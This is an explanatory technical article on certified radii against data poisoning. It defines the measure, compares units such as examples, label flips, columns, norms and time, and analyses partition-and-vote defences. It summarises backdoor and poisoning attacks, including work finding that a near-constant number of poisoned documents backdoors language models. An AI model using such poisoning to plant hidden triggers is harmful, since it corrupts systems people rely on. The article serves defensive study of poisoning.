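# Certified radius as a measure of robustness to data poisoning: how it is defined and how to compare results

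## What a certified radius says about a poisoned training set

Data poisoning means tampering with the examples from which a model learns so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The certified radius of a prediction is an amount of tampering that has been proven unable to change it. If a bank's model refuses a loan and the refusal has a certified radius of five training records, the model would have refused the loan whatever an attacker had done to any five records. Researchers use certified radii to compare defences, but they compute them in such different ways that comparing two published figures directly can mislead.

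Poisoning is a practical concern because many models learn from data that outsiders supply. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. It also lists cases outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

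Availability poisoning, as NIST calls it, aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. Targeted attacks change the predictions on one or a few inputs and leave the rest unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to give the attacker's chosen label to any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image.

Changing a few training examples can be enough to poison a model. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, found an image of a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier could misread as a 4 after two labels were changed in a training set of thousands. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that a backdoor took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless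 of dataset size. This is a reason to state robustness as a count of examples, since the same attack makes up a smaller percentage of a larger dataset.

### From tested defences to proved ones

A common defence is to filter outliers from the training data before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. None of the existing attacks they tried got past them, so a defender who had tested only those attacks would have thought the filters sound. The researchers then designed three new attacks to evade the filters, partly by placing poisoned points close together so that each looked normal beside its neighbours. These attacks raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data.

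Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that stops a known set of attacks may still fail against the next one. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the result a "cat-and-mouse game", which certified defences were meant to end. A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, including ones nobody has invented.

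The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues bound a model's overall loss. For a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, protected by a filter that uses the true centre of each class, they certified a test error of at most 7% after an attacker had added 30% poisoned data. The bound is approximate and assumes, among other things, that training and test data are similar. It also depends on the filter having the true class centres. When the filter instead estimated them from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%.

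Even a firm bound of 7% would allow 70 errors in 1,000 test inputs without identifying which 70, and an attacker who cares about one loan application needs only one error. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, therefore distinguishes such guarantees from pointwise ones, which concern a single input. A pointwise certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant, not that it is correct. If the model is wrong about the applicant, it would have been wrong without the attacker too. Rosenfeld considers pointwise guarantees better for sensitive decisions such as loans and parole, where the worry is that somebody rigged the outcome.

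### The definition

Let *A* be a learning algorithm, *D* a training set and *x* a test input, and let *A*(*D*, *x*) be the label that a model trained on *D* gives to *x*. The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make to the training data. For each budget *r*, it defines a family *B*(*D*, *r*) of possible training sets, including *D* itself. The family grows with the budget because an attacker who can make four changes can do anything that an attacker who can make three can do. Depending on the paper, one change may be a flipped label or an inserted, deleted or replaced example.

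The *robust radius* of *x* is the largest budget at which no allowed change alters the prediction:

> *R*(*x*) = the largest *r* such that *A*(*D′*, *x*) = *A*(*D*, *x*) for every *D′* in *B*(*D*, *r*).

The *certified radius* *C*(*x*) is the largest *r* for which a particular method proves that equality. No valid proof can cover a budget at which some attack succeeds, so 0 ≤ *C*(*x*) ≤ *R*(*x*). The robust radius depends only on the learning algorithm, the data and the threat model, but the certified radius also depends on the proof, so a better proof can raise it without changing the model.

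In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) use a definition of this form and illustrate it with 13 numbers, each coloured white or black. A decision tree with a single split divides them best at 10. Seven of the nine numbers on the lower side are white, so the tree labels the input 5 white. Suppose that an attacker may have contributed up to two of the 13 points. A direct check means training one tree on the full set, 13 on the sets missing one point and 78 on the sets missing two, or 92 in total. It is faster to reason that 10 remains a best place to split whichever two points are removed, and that the worst removal, of two white points, still leaves five white out of seven. The prediction on 5 therefore has a certified radius of at least 2. For 1,000 points and up to ten removals, the direct check would take about 10²³ trees.

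Exact answers are hard to compute even for simple models. Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful set of label flips is NP-complete for linear classifiers, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. Most methods therefore compute only a lower bound. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) give the standard vocabulary in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. A certification algorithm is sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it also issues a guarantee whenever one would be true. If a method is sound but incomplete, its lower bound may be smaller than the true value but never larger.

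A certificate is exact when its certified radius equals the robust radius. Researchers have produced exact certificates in narrow settings. Sosnin and colleagues did so for small linear models with a fixed starting point and a fixed order of training data. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) did so for infinitely wide neural networks when the attacker can only flip labels.

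A simple learner shows how the certified radius can differ from the robust radius. It ignores the loan application and returns the most common label among 101 training records, of which 60 are labeled "refuse" and 41 "approve". After nine flips from "refuse" to "approve", the count is 51 to 50 and the model still predicts "refuse". A tenth flip changes the prediction, so the robust radius is 9. If a proof technique covers only six flips, the certified radius is 6, which is valid but lower than the robust radius. If an attack succeeds with 14 flips, the robust radius is at most 13. Someone with only these two results knows that it lies between 6 and 13. A certified radius of 0 is ambiguous for the same reason, because one altered record may be able to change the prediction, or the proof may have been too weak to rule that out.

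The definition assumes that *A*(*D*, *x*) is a single fixed label, but neural-network training normally involves randomness. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, make training deterministic by fixing the random seeds and sorting the examples beforehand. Jia and colleagues keep the randomness and define the prediction as the label that models trained on random samples of the data would most often give. Their certificate therefore applies to that label, not to the output of any one training run.

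Papers also differ in which training set they build the family around. Many start from a clean *D* and include the sets an attacker could turn it into. In practice, a defender holds a set that may already be poisoned. Drews and colleagues start from that set, and their family contains the sets from which an attacker could have produced it. The two approaches agree when the threat model treats a change and its reverse alike. A radius of 10 computed on the received data then means that, if the attacker made at most ten changes, the original data would have produced the same prediction. When the attacker can only insert examples, the defender has to consider deletions from the received set, as in the example of the 13 numbers.

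Backdoors need more care because the attacker alters the test input as well as the training data. A radius computed for a photograph of a stop sign applies only to that photograph. The same sign with a sticker on it is a different *x*, with its own radius. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on certifying neural-network training, therefore requires a certificate against triggered misclassification to account for both the changes to the training data and the trigger at test time.

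### Where the term came from, and how papers use it

The certified radius began as a measure of robustness to altered test inputs. In that setting, the model has already been trained on clean data, and the attacker slightly changes an image so that the model mislabels it. A certificate gives a distance around the image within which the prediction stays the same. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) recount in *MACER* that earlier methods for proving such distances worked only for shallow networks, until randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, made such proofs possible for large ones. Rosenfeld describes extending smoothing to poisoning by treating the whole training procedure as the function to be smoothed, with the training set as part of its input, and adding noise to the training data. The guarantee has the same form, but the radius is now a distance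 between two training sets, usually measured in whole examples rather than changes in pixel values.

Zhai and colleagues define the certified radius as a lower bound on the robust radius, as described above, but work on poisoning does not use the term consistently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the true maximum number of label flips the "certified radius" and a lower bound on it a pointwise certificate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also define the certified radius as the true maximum. However, their algorithm estimates vote shares by sampling and returns the largest budget those estimates support, which is smaller than or equal to the true maximum, and they call this the certified radius too. The term is also used both ways in the older field, where *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized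 Smoothing* (2025) refers to computing a lower bound on the certified radius.

Other papers use different terms. Jia and colleagues report a "certified poisoning size" and prove it tight, meaning that for any larger budget there is some learning algorithm, consistent with the same bounds on the vote, whose prediction an attacker could overturn or bring to a tie. The algorithm actually in use may withstand more poisoning than the certified size. Levine and Feizi report a "certificate", a lower bound on the size of any distortion that can change the classification; by their theorem, a distortion of exactly the certified size still cannot change it. Gupta and colleagues define "robustness" as the smallest number of flips that succeeds, and note that some authors prefer the largest number that fails, which is one less.

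For the crude loan model, the robustness in Gupta's sense is 10, and the certified radius is 9 in Mohgaonkar's sense and 6 in Zhai's. All three values are correct, but the first two are properties of the model, while the third is what one proof could establish.

A worse confusion arises when one experiment involves both poisoning and the older radius. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to training images, leaving the labels correct, to shrink the certified radius of the resulting model. They cut the average radius for a chosen class by more than 30%. This radius measures how far someone can alter a *test* image without changing the model's prediction. Even a large radius of this kind guarantees nothing about how much poisoning the model can withstand.

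Papers usually summarise a defence over many inputs by its certified accuracy at *r*, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. For example, suppose a model classifies one input correctly with radius 5, a second correctly with radius 2, and a third wrongly with radius 8. Its certified accuracy is two thirds at *r* = 2, one third at *r* = 3 and zero at *r* = 6. The third input never counts because its prediction is wrong, even though that prediction is certified to withstand the most poisoning.

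## What one unit of the radius counts

The budget *r* in the definition of a certified radius has no fixed unit, so each paper chooses its own. The unit may be a whole training example, a single pixel value, a geometric distance between two datasets, or a month. Readers can compare two radii only in the same unit, and some units cannot be converted into each other.

Suppose a method proves that a prediction stays the same for every training set in a family *B*₁. The same proof covers any family contained in *B*₁, but it doesn't show whether the prediction changes for training sets outside *B*₁. For each conversion below, we therefore find the largest budget in the new unit whose training sets all belong to *B*₁. This doesn't use any information about the model, so a proof carried out directly in the new unit may give a larger radius.

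### Whole examples

Most certificates measure the radius in training examples. Chen and colleagues list six threat models of this kind: insertion only, deletion only, modification only, modification with insertion, modification with deletion, and all three together. Each insertion, deletion or modification of an example counts as one unit. Modifying an example means replacing its features, its label or both.

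Two counts show how these models nest. Let *a* be the number of original examples missing from the poisoned set, and *b* the number of examples in the poisoned set that are not in the original. An insertion raises *b* by one, a deletion raises *a* by one, and a modification raises both by one.

| The attacker may | Allowed values of *a* and *b* | A certificate also covers |
|---|---|---|
| insert | *a* = 0, *b* ≤ *r* | nothing else |
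| delete | *b* = 0, *a* ≤ *r* | nothing else |
| modify | *a* = *b* ≤ *r* | nothing else |
| insert and modify | *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *r* | insert; modify |
| delete and modify | *b* ≤ *a* ≤ *r* | delete; modify |
| insert, delete and modify | *a* ≤ *r* and *b* ≤ *r* | all the others |

A larger family of allowed changes is harder to certify, so the same votes can give very different radii. Jia and colleagues give separate formulas for bagging, which trains many models on small random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. With 60,000 training examples, samples of 30, and a winning label whose vote share exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.5, the formulas certify 1,370 deletions, 816 insertions or 572 modifications. Deletions are the easiest to withstand because they only shrink the clean data, while a modification removes a good example and adds a bad one. In their experiments, certified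 accuracy against modifications was the same as against any mix of the three. With identical votes, a radius that covers only deletions could therefore be more than twice one that covers modifications.

A defender who starts from the received set, which may already be poisoned, must swap *a* and *b*. To guard against insertions and modifications, the defender therefore needs a certificate against deletions and modifications.

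Some certificates also hold only if the order of the data stays fixed. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker substitute up to *n* examples but assume that each substitute takes the same place in the training sequence as the example it replaces. Their threat model is the "modify" row with this extra condition, so it excludes deletions, insertions and reshuffling. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training, so their certificate holds whatever order the data arrive in.

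### Two distances between training sets

Chen and colleagues leave out the model that combines insertion with deletion, because deleting *k* examples and inserting *k* new ones has the same effect as modifying *k*. That is right as long as one deletion and one insertion together cost a single unit. Levine and Feizi charge for them separately, which gives a seventh threat model, *a* + *b* ≤ *r*, and a different distance between training sets:

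> symmetric difference = |*D* ∖ *D′*| + |*D′* ∖ *D*| = *a* + *b*

Jia and colleagues use this one instead:

> edit count = max(|*D*|, |*D′*|) − |*D* ∩ *D′*| = max(*a*, *b*)

"Edit count" is a convenient name for the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turns *D* into *D′*. The second equality holds because |*D*| is the number of shared examples plus *a*, and |*D′*| is that number plus *b*. Subtracting the number of shared examples from the larger of |*D*| and |*D′*| therefore leaves the larger of *a* and *b*.

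For a single modification, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the symmetric difference is 2 and the edit count is 1. A single insertion or deletion counts as 1 under both measures. Suppose an attacker replaces four of a bank's 1,000 loan records and inserts three more. The poisoned set has 1,003 records, 996 of them from the original. The edit count is 1,003 − 996 = 7, and the symmetric difference is 4 + 7 = 11.

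The safe conversions follow from a short inequality:

> max(*a*, *b*) ≤ *a* + *b* ≤ 2 · max(*a*, *b*)

A certified radius of *r* in edit count implies a certified radius of at least *r* in symmetric difference. Any training set within symmetric difference *r* has *a* + *b* ≤ *r*, so max(*a*, *b*) ≤ *r* and the certificate covers it.

A certified radius *r* in symmetric difference implies a radius of at least ⌊*r*/2⌋ in edit count, where ⌊*r*/2⌋ is half of *r* rounded down. Any training set within that edit count has *a* + *b* ≤ 2⌊*r*/2⌋ ≤ *r*, so the certificate covers it.

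Containment alone cannot guarantee a larger radius in either direction. A set with *r* + 1 insertions is at distance *r* + 1 in both measures, and ⌊*r*/2⌋ + 1 modifications have a symmetric difference greater than *r*. Converting a radius to the other measure and back also reduces it. For example, a radius of 9 in symmetric difference becomes 4 in edit count, which converts back to 4 in symmetric difference.

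### Label flips

A label flip is a modification that changes only the label, so a certificate against *r* arbitrary modifications also covers *r* label flips. In symmetric difference, a flip counts as 2 because it removes one record and adds another, so a radius of *r* in that distance covers ⌊*r*/2⌋ flips.

A certificate against label flips does not imply one against general poisoning, as Levine and Feizi's two defences show. Their general defence splits the training set into parts, trains one base classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. Their label-flip defence gives every base classifier all the training images without labels, plus the labels from its own part. It assigns images to parts without regard to their labels, so a flipped label affects one base classifier, whereas removing a record and inserting another might affect two. But an altered image reaches every base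 classifier, so a certificate for 300 label flips from this defence gives no guarantee against an attacker who alters one image.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 300 label flips with the second defence, and against nine insertions or deletions with the first. A label flip counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the first defence's nine changes cover only four flips. On a set of German traffic signs, the published medians are 176 flips for the second defence and 20 insertions or deletions, equivalent to 10 flips, for the first. Much of this gap arises because the second defence assumes the images can be trusted, which lets it train better base classifiers. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that checks its application forms but lets outsiders report who defaulted,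 though not for a company that scrapes pictures from the web.

### Single features

Other methods count something smaller than an example. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) combine the training features, the training labels and the features of the test input into one list. The certified radius is the number of entries that an attacker may change to any value. They trained on 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Each training image contributes 784 pixels and a label, and the test image contributes 784 pixels, so the list has 100 × 785 + 784 = 79,284 entries. Their method guaranteed a correct label for 36% of the test images when an attacker changed any two entries.

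To set this method beside bagging, Jia and colleagues needed to turn *F* certified entries into a number of examples. An example with *d* features has *d* + 1 entries, counting its label. An attacker who rewrites *r* examples changes at most *r*(*d* + 1) entries, and the certificate covers that whenever *r*(*d* + 1) ≤ *F*. So *F* certified entries give at least

> ⌊*F* / (*d* + 1)⌋ arbitrary modifications.

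For MNIST, *d* is 784 and one example counts as 785 entries. A certificate for 784 changed entries therefore covers zero examples, and a certificate for anywhere from 785 to 1,569 covers one.

The rule is valid because it assumes the worst replacement, in which every pixel and the label change, but this assumption also makes it conservative. Replacing a handwritten 1 with a 7 leaves much of the black background unchanged, so the certificate would cover many single replacements even though the converted figure is zero. The figure also doesn't reflect the certificate's coverage of weaker attacks. The same 784 entries cover 784 label flips, one altered pixel in each of 784 images, or one image with every pixel changed but its label intact. Within a single image, only changing all 784 pixels and the label exceeds the budget, and arbitrary modification allows that.

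A radius of *r* arbitrary modifications to examples covers changes to at least *r* entries of the training data, because changes to *r* entries touch at most *r* examples. If the attacker concentrates the changes in *r* examples, the radius covers all *r*(*d* + 1) of their entries.

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) lets the attacker alter up to *r* examples and up to *s* entries in each, where an entry is a feature or the label. The certified radius is the largest *r* that the method can prove for a chosen *s*, so it means little without the value of *s*. A radius of 100 at *s* = 1 allows one changed pixel or one flipped label in each of 100 images. If each example has *d* features, setting *s* = *d* + 1 allows *r* arbitrary modifications. For smaller *s*, no radius covers even one arbitrary modification, because replacing a single example can change more than *s* entries.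 A certificate for *F* changed entries in total also covers ⌊*F*/*s*⌋ examples with up to *s* changes each. For *F* = 784 and *s* = 10, that is 78 examples.

### Whole columns of features

The word "feature" can also mean a column of the data table, such as the income field in every loan record. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) certifies the number of columns that an attacker may control. The ℓ₀ in the title counts changed features, however large the change. The motivating case is a network of sensors, each of which supplies one column. An attacker who captures one sensor can falsify its reading in the test input and in 100% of the training examples, so a certificate for a number of examples gives no guarantee against this attack.

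Their defence trains each base classifier on its own group of columns, so a column the attacker controls can change at most one vote. A column falsified in both training and test data counts once. They reported median radii of 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. A pixel here is a position in the image, so 12 pixels cover 720,000 values across MNIST's 60,000 training images, whereas two pixels as Wang and colleagues count them are only two values.

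A radius of *r* columns also covers changes to any *r* single feature values, since they lie in at most *r* columns. It does not convert to a radius in examples, because replacing one image can change all 784 columns, and the main version of the certificate assumes the labels are not poisoned. A radius in examples does not convert to columns either, because each column includes a value from every example. A radius of *F* single feature values would convert to ⌊*F*/(*n* + 1)⌋ columns for *n* training examples, by the same reasoning as the rule of Jia and colleagues, because a column has one value per training example and one in the test input.

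### Norm bounds on the size of a change

When a certificate counts changed entries, a pixel that moves from 0 to 0.01 counts the same as one that moves from 0 to 1. Norm-bounded certificates measure the size of the change instead. They suit clean-label attacks, in which the attacker slightly changes training images but keeps their correct labels, so that a person checking the data sees nothing wrong.

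Sosnin and colleagues write such a budget as three numbers. The attacker may alter up to *n* examples, change each feature of an altered example by at most ε, and change its label by at most ν. Setting ν to zero gives clean-label attacks, and setting ε to zero gives label flips. A radius in this threat model is a pair, (*n*, ε), stated with the rule for labels. A certificate for *n* arbitrary modifications covers (*n*, ε) for every ε. A certificate for (*n*, ε) covers *n* arbitrary modifications only when ε spans the full range of every feature and the attacker may also change the label freely. For example, a proof that allows 1,000 images to change by up to 0.01 per feature does not cover an attacker who replaces one image outright.

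Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, put a single bound on the whole training set. Write δᵢ for the change to the features of example *i*, and ‖δᵢ‖ for its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its features. The certificate holds whenever

> √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < *R*.

The attacker may use this budget on one image or spread it over many. If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to *r* images, the condition becomes ‖δ‖ < *R*/√*r*. With *R* = 1, the certificate covers a change of just under 1 to one image, just under 0.5 to each of four, or just under 0.1 to each of 100. A whole-dataset radius therefore converts to pairs (*n*, ε), with ε measured in L2, as long as ε√*n* < *R*. A pair converts back only if *n* covers the entire training set, because an attacker with a whole-dataset budget can change every image slightly. Levine and Feizi point out that the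 largest certificate they found reported for this method, on 13,007 images of ones and sevens, was only two pixels across all the images together.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, also measure a distance between whole datasets. They add random noise to the training images, remove it with a diffusion model (a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures), and train on the result. To draw a curve of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, they trained 10,000 models, whose accuracy without poisoning fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. They describe their distance as the sum of the changes to all the images, which differs from the root of the summed squares. If 100 images each move by 0.01, the sum is 1 and the root of the summed squares is 0.1. A certified radius *R* in the root form also guarantees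 *R* in the sum form, but converting from the sum form to the root form can shrink the radius by a factor of up to √*n* for *n* images.

Hong and colleagues highlight a certified radius of 0.1 in L2. At the corresponding noise level, when a victim retrained an existing model on poisoned data, one attack's success rate fell from 99% to zero and another's from 100% to 4%, while accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point. These results were measured against known attacks, and the certificate itself covers much less. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, changing one colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 moves the dataset by 1, ten times the radius. Shifting every value of a single CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, the smallest step a standard image file can record, moves the dataset by √3072/255, or about 0.22.

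A radius of 0.1 therefore cannot be converted to a number of arbitrary examples. Treating it as zero examples would also be misleading, because the certificate rules out attacks that spread faint changes over any number of images, provided the attacker leaves the labels unchanged.

### Changes to the test input

Backdoor certificates differ in how they treat the trigger in the test input, so two backdoor radii of the same size may correspond to different guarantees.

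Zhang and colleagues set the strictest condition, requiring *A*(*D′*, *x′*) = *A*(*D*, *x*) for every poisoned set *D′* within the budget and every *x′* that differs from *x* in at most *s* features. Even if the model has a backdoor and the input contains the trigger, the predicted label must match the one the clean model gives to the clean input. The radius *r* counts only training examples, so changes to the test input do not add to it.

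Wang and colleagues count changes to the test input and changes to the training data toward the same radius. Their radius of 2 covers a one-pixel trigger in the test image and the same pixel in one training image. If the attacker also flips that training image's label, the total is 3, which exceeds the certified radius.

Weber and colleagues compare a model trained with the triggers to one trained without them, and give both the same triggered test input. If a sticker on a stop sign would confuse even the model trained without triggers, the certificate still holds, because both models make the same mistake. The comparison removes the triggers from the training images but keeps the attacker's labels. They state that the defence may remain vulnerable to label flipping.

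A radius of the kind Zhang and colleagues compute also covers attacks that change only the training data, since the attacker may leave the test input unchanged. A radius for training-data attacks does not cover backdoor attacks, but a defender could in principle derive a backdoor radius by certifying every input the attacker might present. If they all have the same predicted label, the smallest of their radii is the backdoor radius. For a black-and-white MNIST image and a trigger of at most two pixels, the defender would have to check 307,721 inputs, and the number soon becomes unmanageable for larger triggers.

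### Time

All the units so far assume that an attacker can do only a limited amount of tampering. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, doubt that this holds for data from the open web, where someone who can post one poisoned page can post thousands, or can pose as many users. They propose to limit the attack in time instead. Every example has a birth date, when it became available for collection, and the attacker cannot forge it, so an attacker who starts in October cannot produce an example dated June. The attacker can still block a genuine upload and resubmit it later, as long as both dates fall within the attack period.

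Two budgets follow, both in whole periods such as months and both computed from the dates of all the examples that the attacker inserted or removed:

> earliness = (end of data collection) − (earliest date) + 1
>
> duration = (latest date) − (earliest date) + 1

If collection ends in December and the attacker is active in October and November, the earliness is 3 and the duration is 2. Neither budget limits the number of examples the attacker can change. In Wang and Feizi's benchmark of news headlines, which averaged 2,703 a month, an attack with a duration of one month could remove all of that month's headlines and insert any number of others. Their definition also requires the poisoned model to give the correct label, so an input that the clean model gets wrong has no temporal robustness.

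Their baseline defence trains a new model each period on recent data and takes a majority vote among the latest models. Suppose twelve models vote, each trained only on data from a different month. The ten oldest vote for label A and the two newest for label B. A three-month attack can flip at most three votes, which leaves A ahead by 7 to 5, while a fourth month could produce a tie. If ties don't count as safe, the certified duration is 3 months. An attack that began within the last five months controls only the five newest models. Two of those already vote for B, so A again wins by 7 to 5, and the certified earliness is 5 months. If each model instead trained on two months of data, a three-month attack could affect four models, and the certified duration would drop to 2 months.

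An attack's earliness is never smaller than its duration, because the attack cannot end after data collection does. A certified duration of τ therefore implies a certified earliness of at least τ. The reverse is not true, because a one-month attack five years ago has a short duration but a large earliness.

A certified radius measured in time implies almost nothing about one measured in number of examples, and vice versa. A single inserted or deleted example has a duration of 1, so any positive certified duration covers it, but two examples dated years apart may exceed the certified duration. Conversely, a certificate for 500 examples does not cover an attacker who can post any number of examples, even for only one month.

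### Which conversions exist

In the table, *d* is the number of features in an example and *F* is a number of single entries. "None" means that the certificate alone implies no positive radius, except in the limiting cases described above, such as an ε that spans the full range of every feature.

| Certified radius | Unit wanted | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| *r* in edit count | symmetric difference | *r* |
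| *r* in edit count | insertions, deletions, modifications or label flips alone | *r* |
| *r* in symmetric difference | edit count, modifications or label flips | ⌊*r*/2⌋ |
| *r* in symmetric difference | insertions or deletions alone | *r* |
| *r* modifications | label flips | *r* |
| *r* modifications | insertions or deletions | none |
| *r* label flips | modifications | none |
| *F* single features and labels | modifications | ⌊*F*/(*d* + 1)⌋ |
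| *F* single features and labels | label flips | *F* |
| *r* modifications | single features and labels in the training data | *r* |
| *r* examples with at most *s* changed entries each, *s* ≤ *d* | modifications | none |
| *r* columns | single feature values | *r* |
| *r* columns | modifications | none |
| *r* modifications | columns | none |
| *r* modifications | examples that each move by at most ε | *r*, for any ε |
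| *n* examples that each move by at most ε | modifications | none |
| *R* in L2 over the whole training set | *n* examples that each move by at most ε in L2 | every pair with ε√*n* < *R* |
| *R* in L2 over the whole training set, such as 0.1 | modifications or label flips | none |
| *r* modifications | L2 over the whole training set | none |
| *r* examples, with changes to the test input allowed | the same changes to training examples alone | *r* |
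| *r* examples, with the test input fixed | the same, with changes to the test input allowed | none |
| duration τ | earliness | τ |
| earliness τ | duration | none |
| duration τ ≥ 1 | symmetric difference | 1 |
| *r* in edit count or symmetric difference | duration or earliness | none |

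## Radii from splitting the training set and voting

Levine and Feizi's defence, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), splits the training set among many models and combines their predictions by vote. Each example affects only one model, so an attacker who changes a few examples can change only a few votes. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described DPA and its variants as the state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning.

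### From votes to a radius

The defender first needs a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide the sum by *k*, and use the remainder to assign the image to one of *k* parts. Other rules would also work if an example's part depends only on that example. Otherwise an attacker could move clean examples between parts by inserting a single poisoned one.

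The defender then trains one base classifier on each part, with the randomness fixed so that the same part always yields the same classifier. Given a test input, every base classifier votes for a class. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class with the lower number.

Let *c* be the winning class and *n*ⱼ the number of votes for class *j*. Let *t*ⱼ be 1 if class *j* has a lower number than *c*, and 0 otherwise. The certified radius, in symmetric difference, is

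> *r* = ⌊(*n*꜀ − *m*) / 2⌋, where *m* is the largest value of *n*ⱼ + *t*ⱼ among the other classes.

To prove this, suppose an attacker makes *s* ≤ *r* insertions and deletions. Each one changes only one part, so at least *k* − *s* parts are unchanged and their classifiers vote as before. The winner *c* loses at most *s* votes and any rival *j* gains at most *s*, so the gap shrinks by at most 2*s* ≤ 2*r*. By the formula, *n*꜀ − *n*ⱼ − 2*r* ≥ *t*ⱼ, so after the attack *c* is at least level with every rival that would lose a tie to it, and at least one vote ahead of every rival that would win one. The prediction therefore stays the same.

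Suppose 100 parts produce 58 votes for class A, 30 for class B and 12 for class C. If A has the lowest class number, the gap of 28 votes gives a radius of 14 insertions or deletions. Switching 14 votes from A to B would leave each with 44, and A would win the tie. If B has a lower class number than A, B would win that tie, so the radius is 27/2 rounded down, or 13.

A modification can change two votes, so the two radii cover 7 and 6 modifications. A label flip is also a modification, but it can change only one vote, because the pixel-sum rule doesn't use labels and the relabelled image stays in its part. The radius of 14 therefore covers 14 flips, although the general conversion from symmetric difference guarantees only 7. Likewise, a radius of 9 from this version of DPA covers 9 flips, although the general conversion guarantees only 4.

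*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to graphs and other linked data, where one poisoned object may affect several parts. If each unit of the attack can affect at most *q* parts, the proof above gives a radius of (*n*꜀ − *m*)/(2*q*), rounded down. For DPA on images, *q* is 1 for an insertion, a deletion or a flip, and 2 for a modification.

### How the number of parts limits the radius

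The largest possible gap is *k*, when the vote is unanimous, so no radius can exceed *k*/2. With 100 parts, even a prediction that would survive 1,000 insertions gets a radius of at most 50.

The proof also assumes that a part's vote is lost as soon as one example in that part changes. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, each part holds about 1,000 images, and altering one of them may well not change the classifier's vote. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove this assumption by calculating how many flips each base classifier can withstand. The assumption does have one benefit that the radius doesn't show. Once a part counts as lost, further changes to it don't count against the radius, so the radius of 14 in the example also covers an attacker who rewrites every example in any 14 parts, about 14% of the data.

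*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports an experiment that suggests voting can resist attacks much larger than the certified radius. An attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model, to inject a chosen subject, such as Starbucks, into its output. Across six tests, the attack succeeded between 9% and 47% of the time against a single model, but at most 3% of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. A vote of 20 models can certify at most 10 changed examples, far fewer than this attack changed. However, the experiment tested only one known attack, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

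A defender can raise the largest possible certified radius by splitting the training set into more parts, but each base classifier then has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi's results, presented in 2021, were the first certificates against general poisoning of this kind. The median radii are measured in training examples inserted or deleted.

| Dataset | Parts | Ceiling | Median radius | Accuracy without poisoning | Average accuracy of one base classifier |
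|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 600 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 1,500 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 125 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 500 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 25 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 50 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that the vote remains accurate with only 20 training images per part. With 3,000 parts, a single base classifier is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time and the median certified radius rises. On the harder datasets, the median falls as the number of parts grows. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, there is no median because the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images even without an attack.

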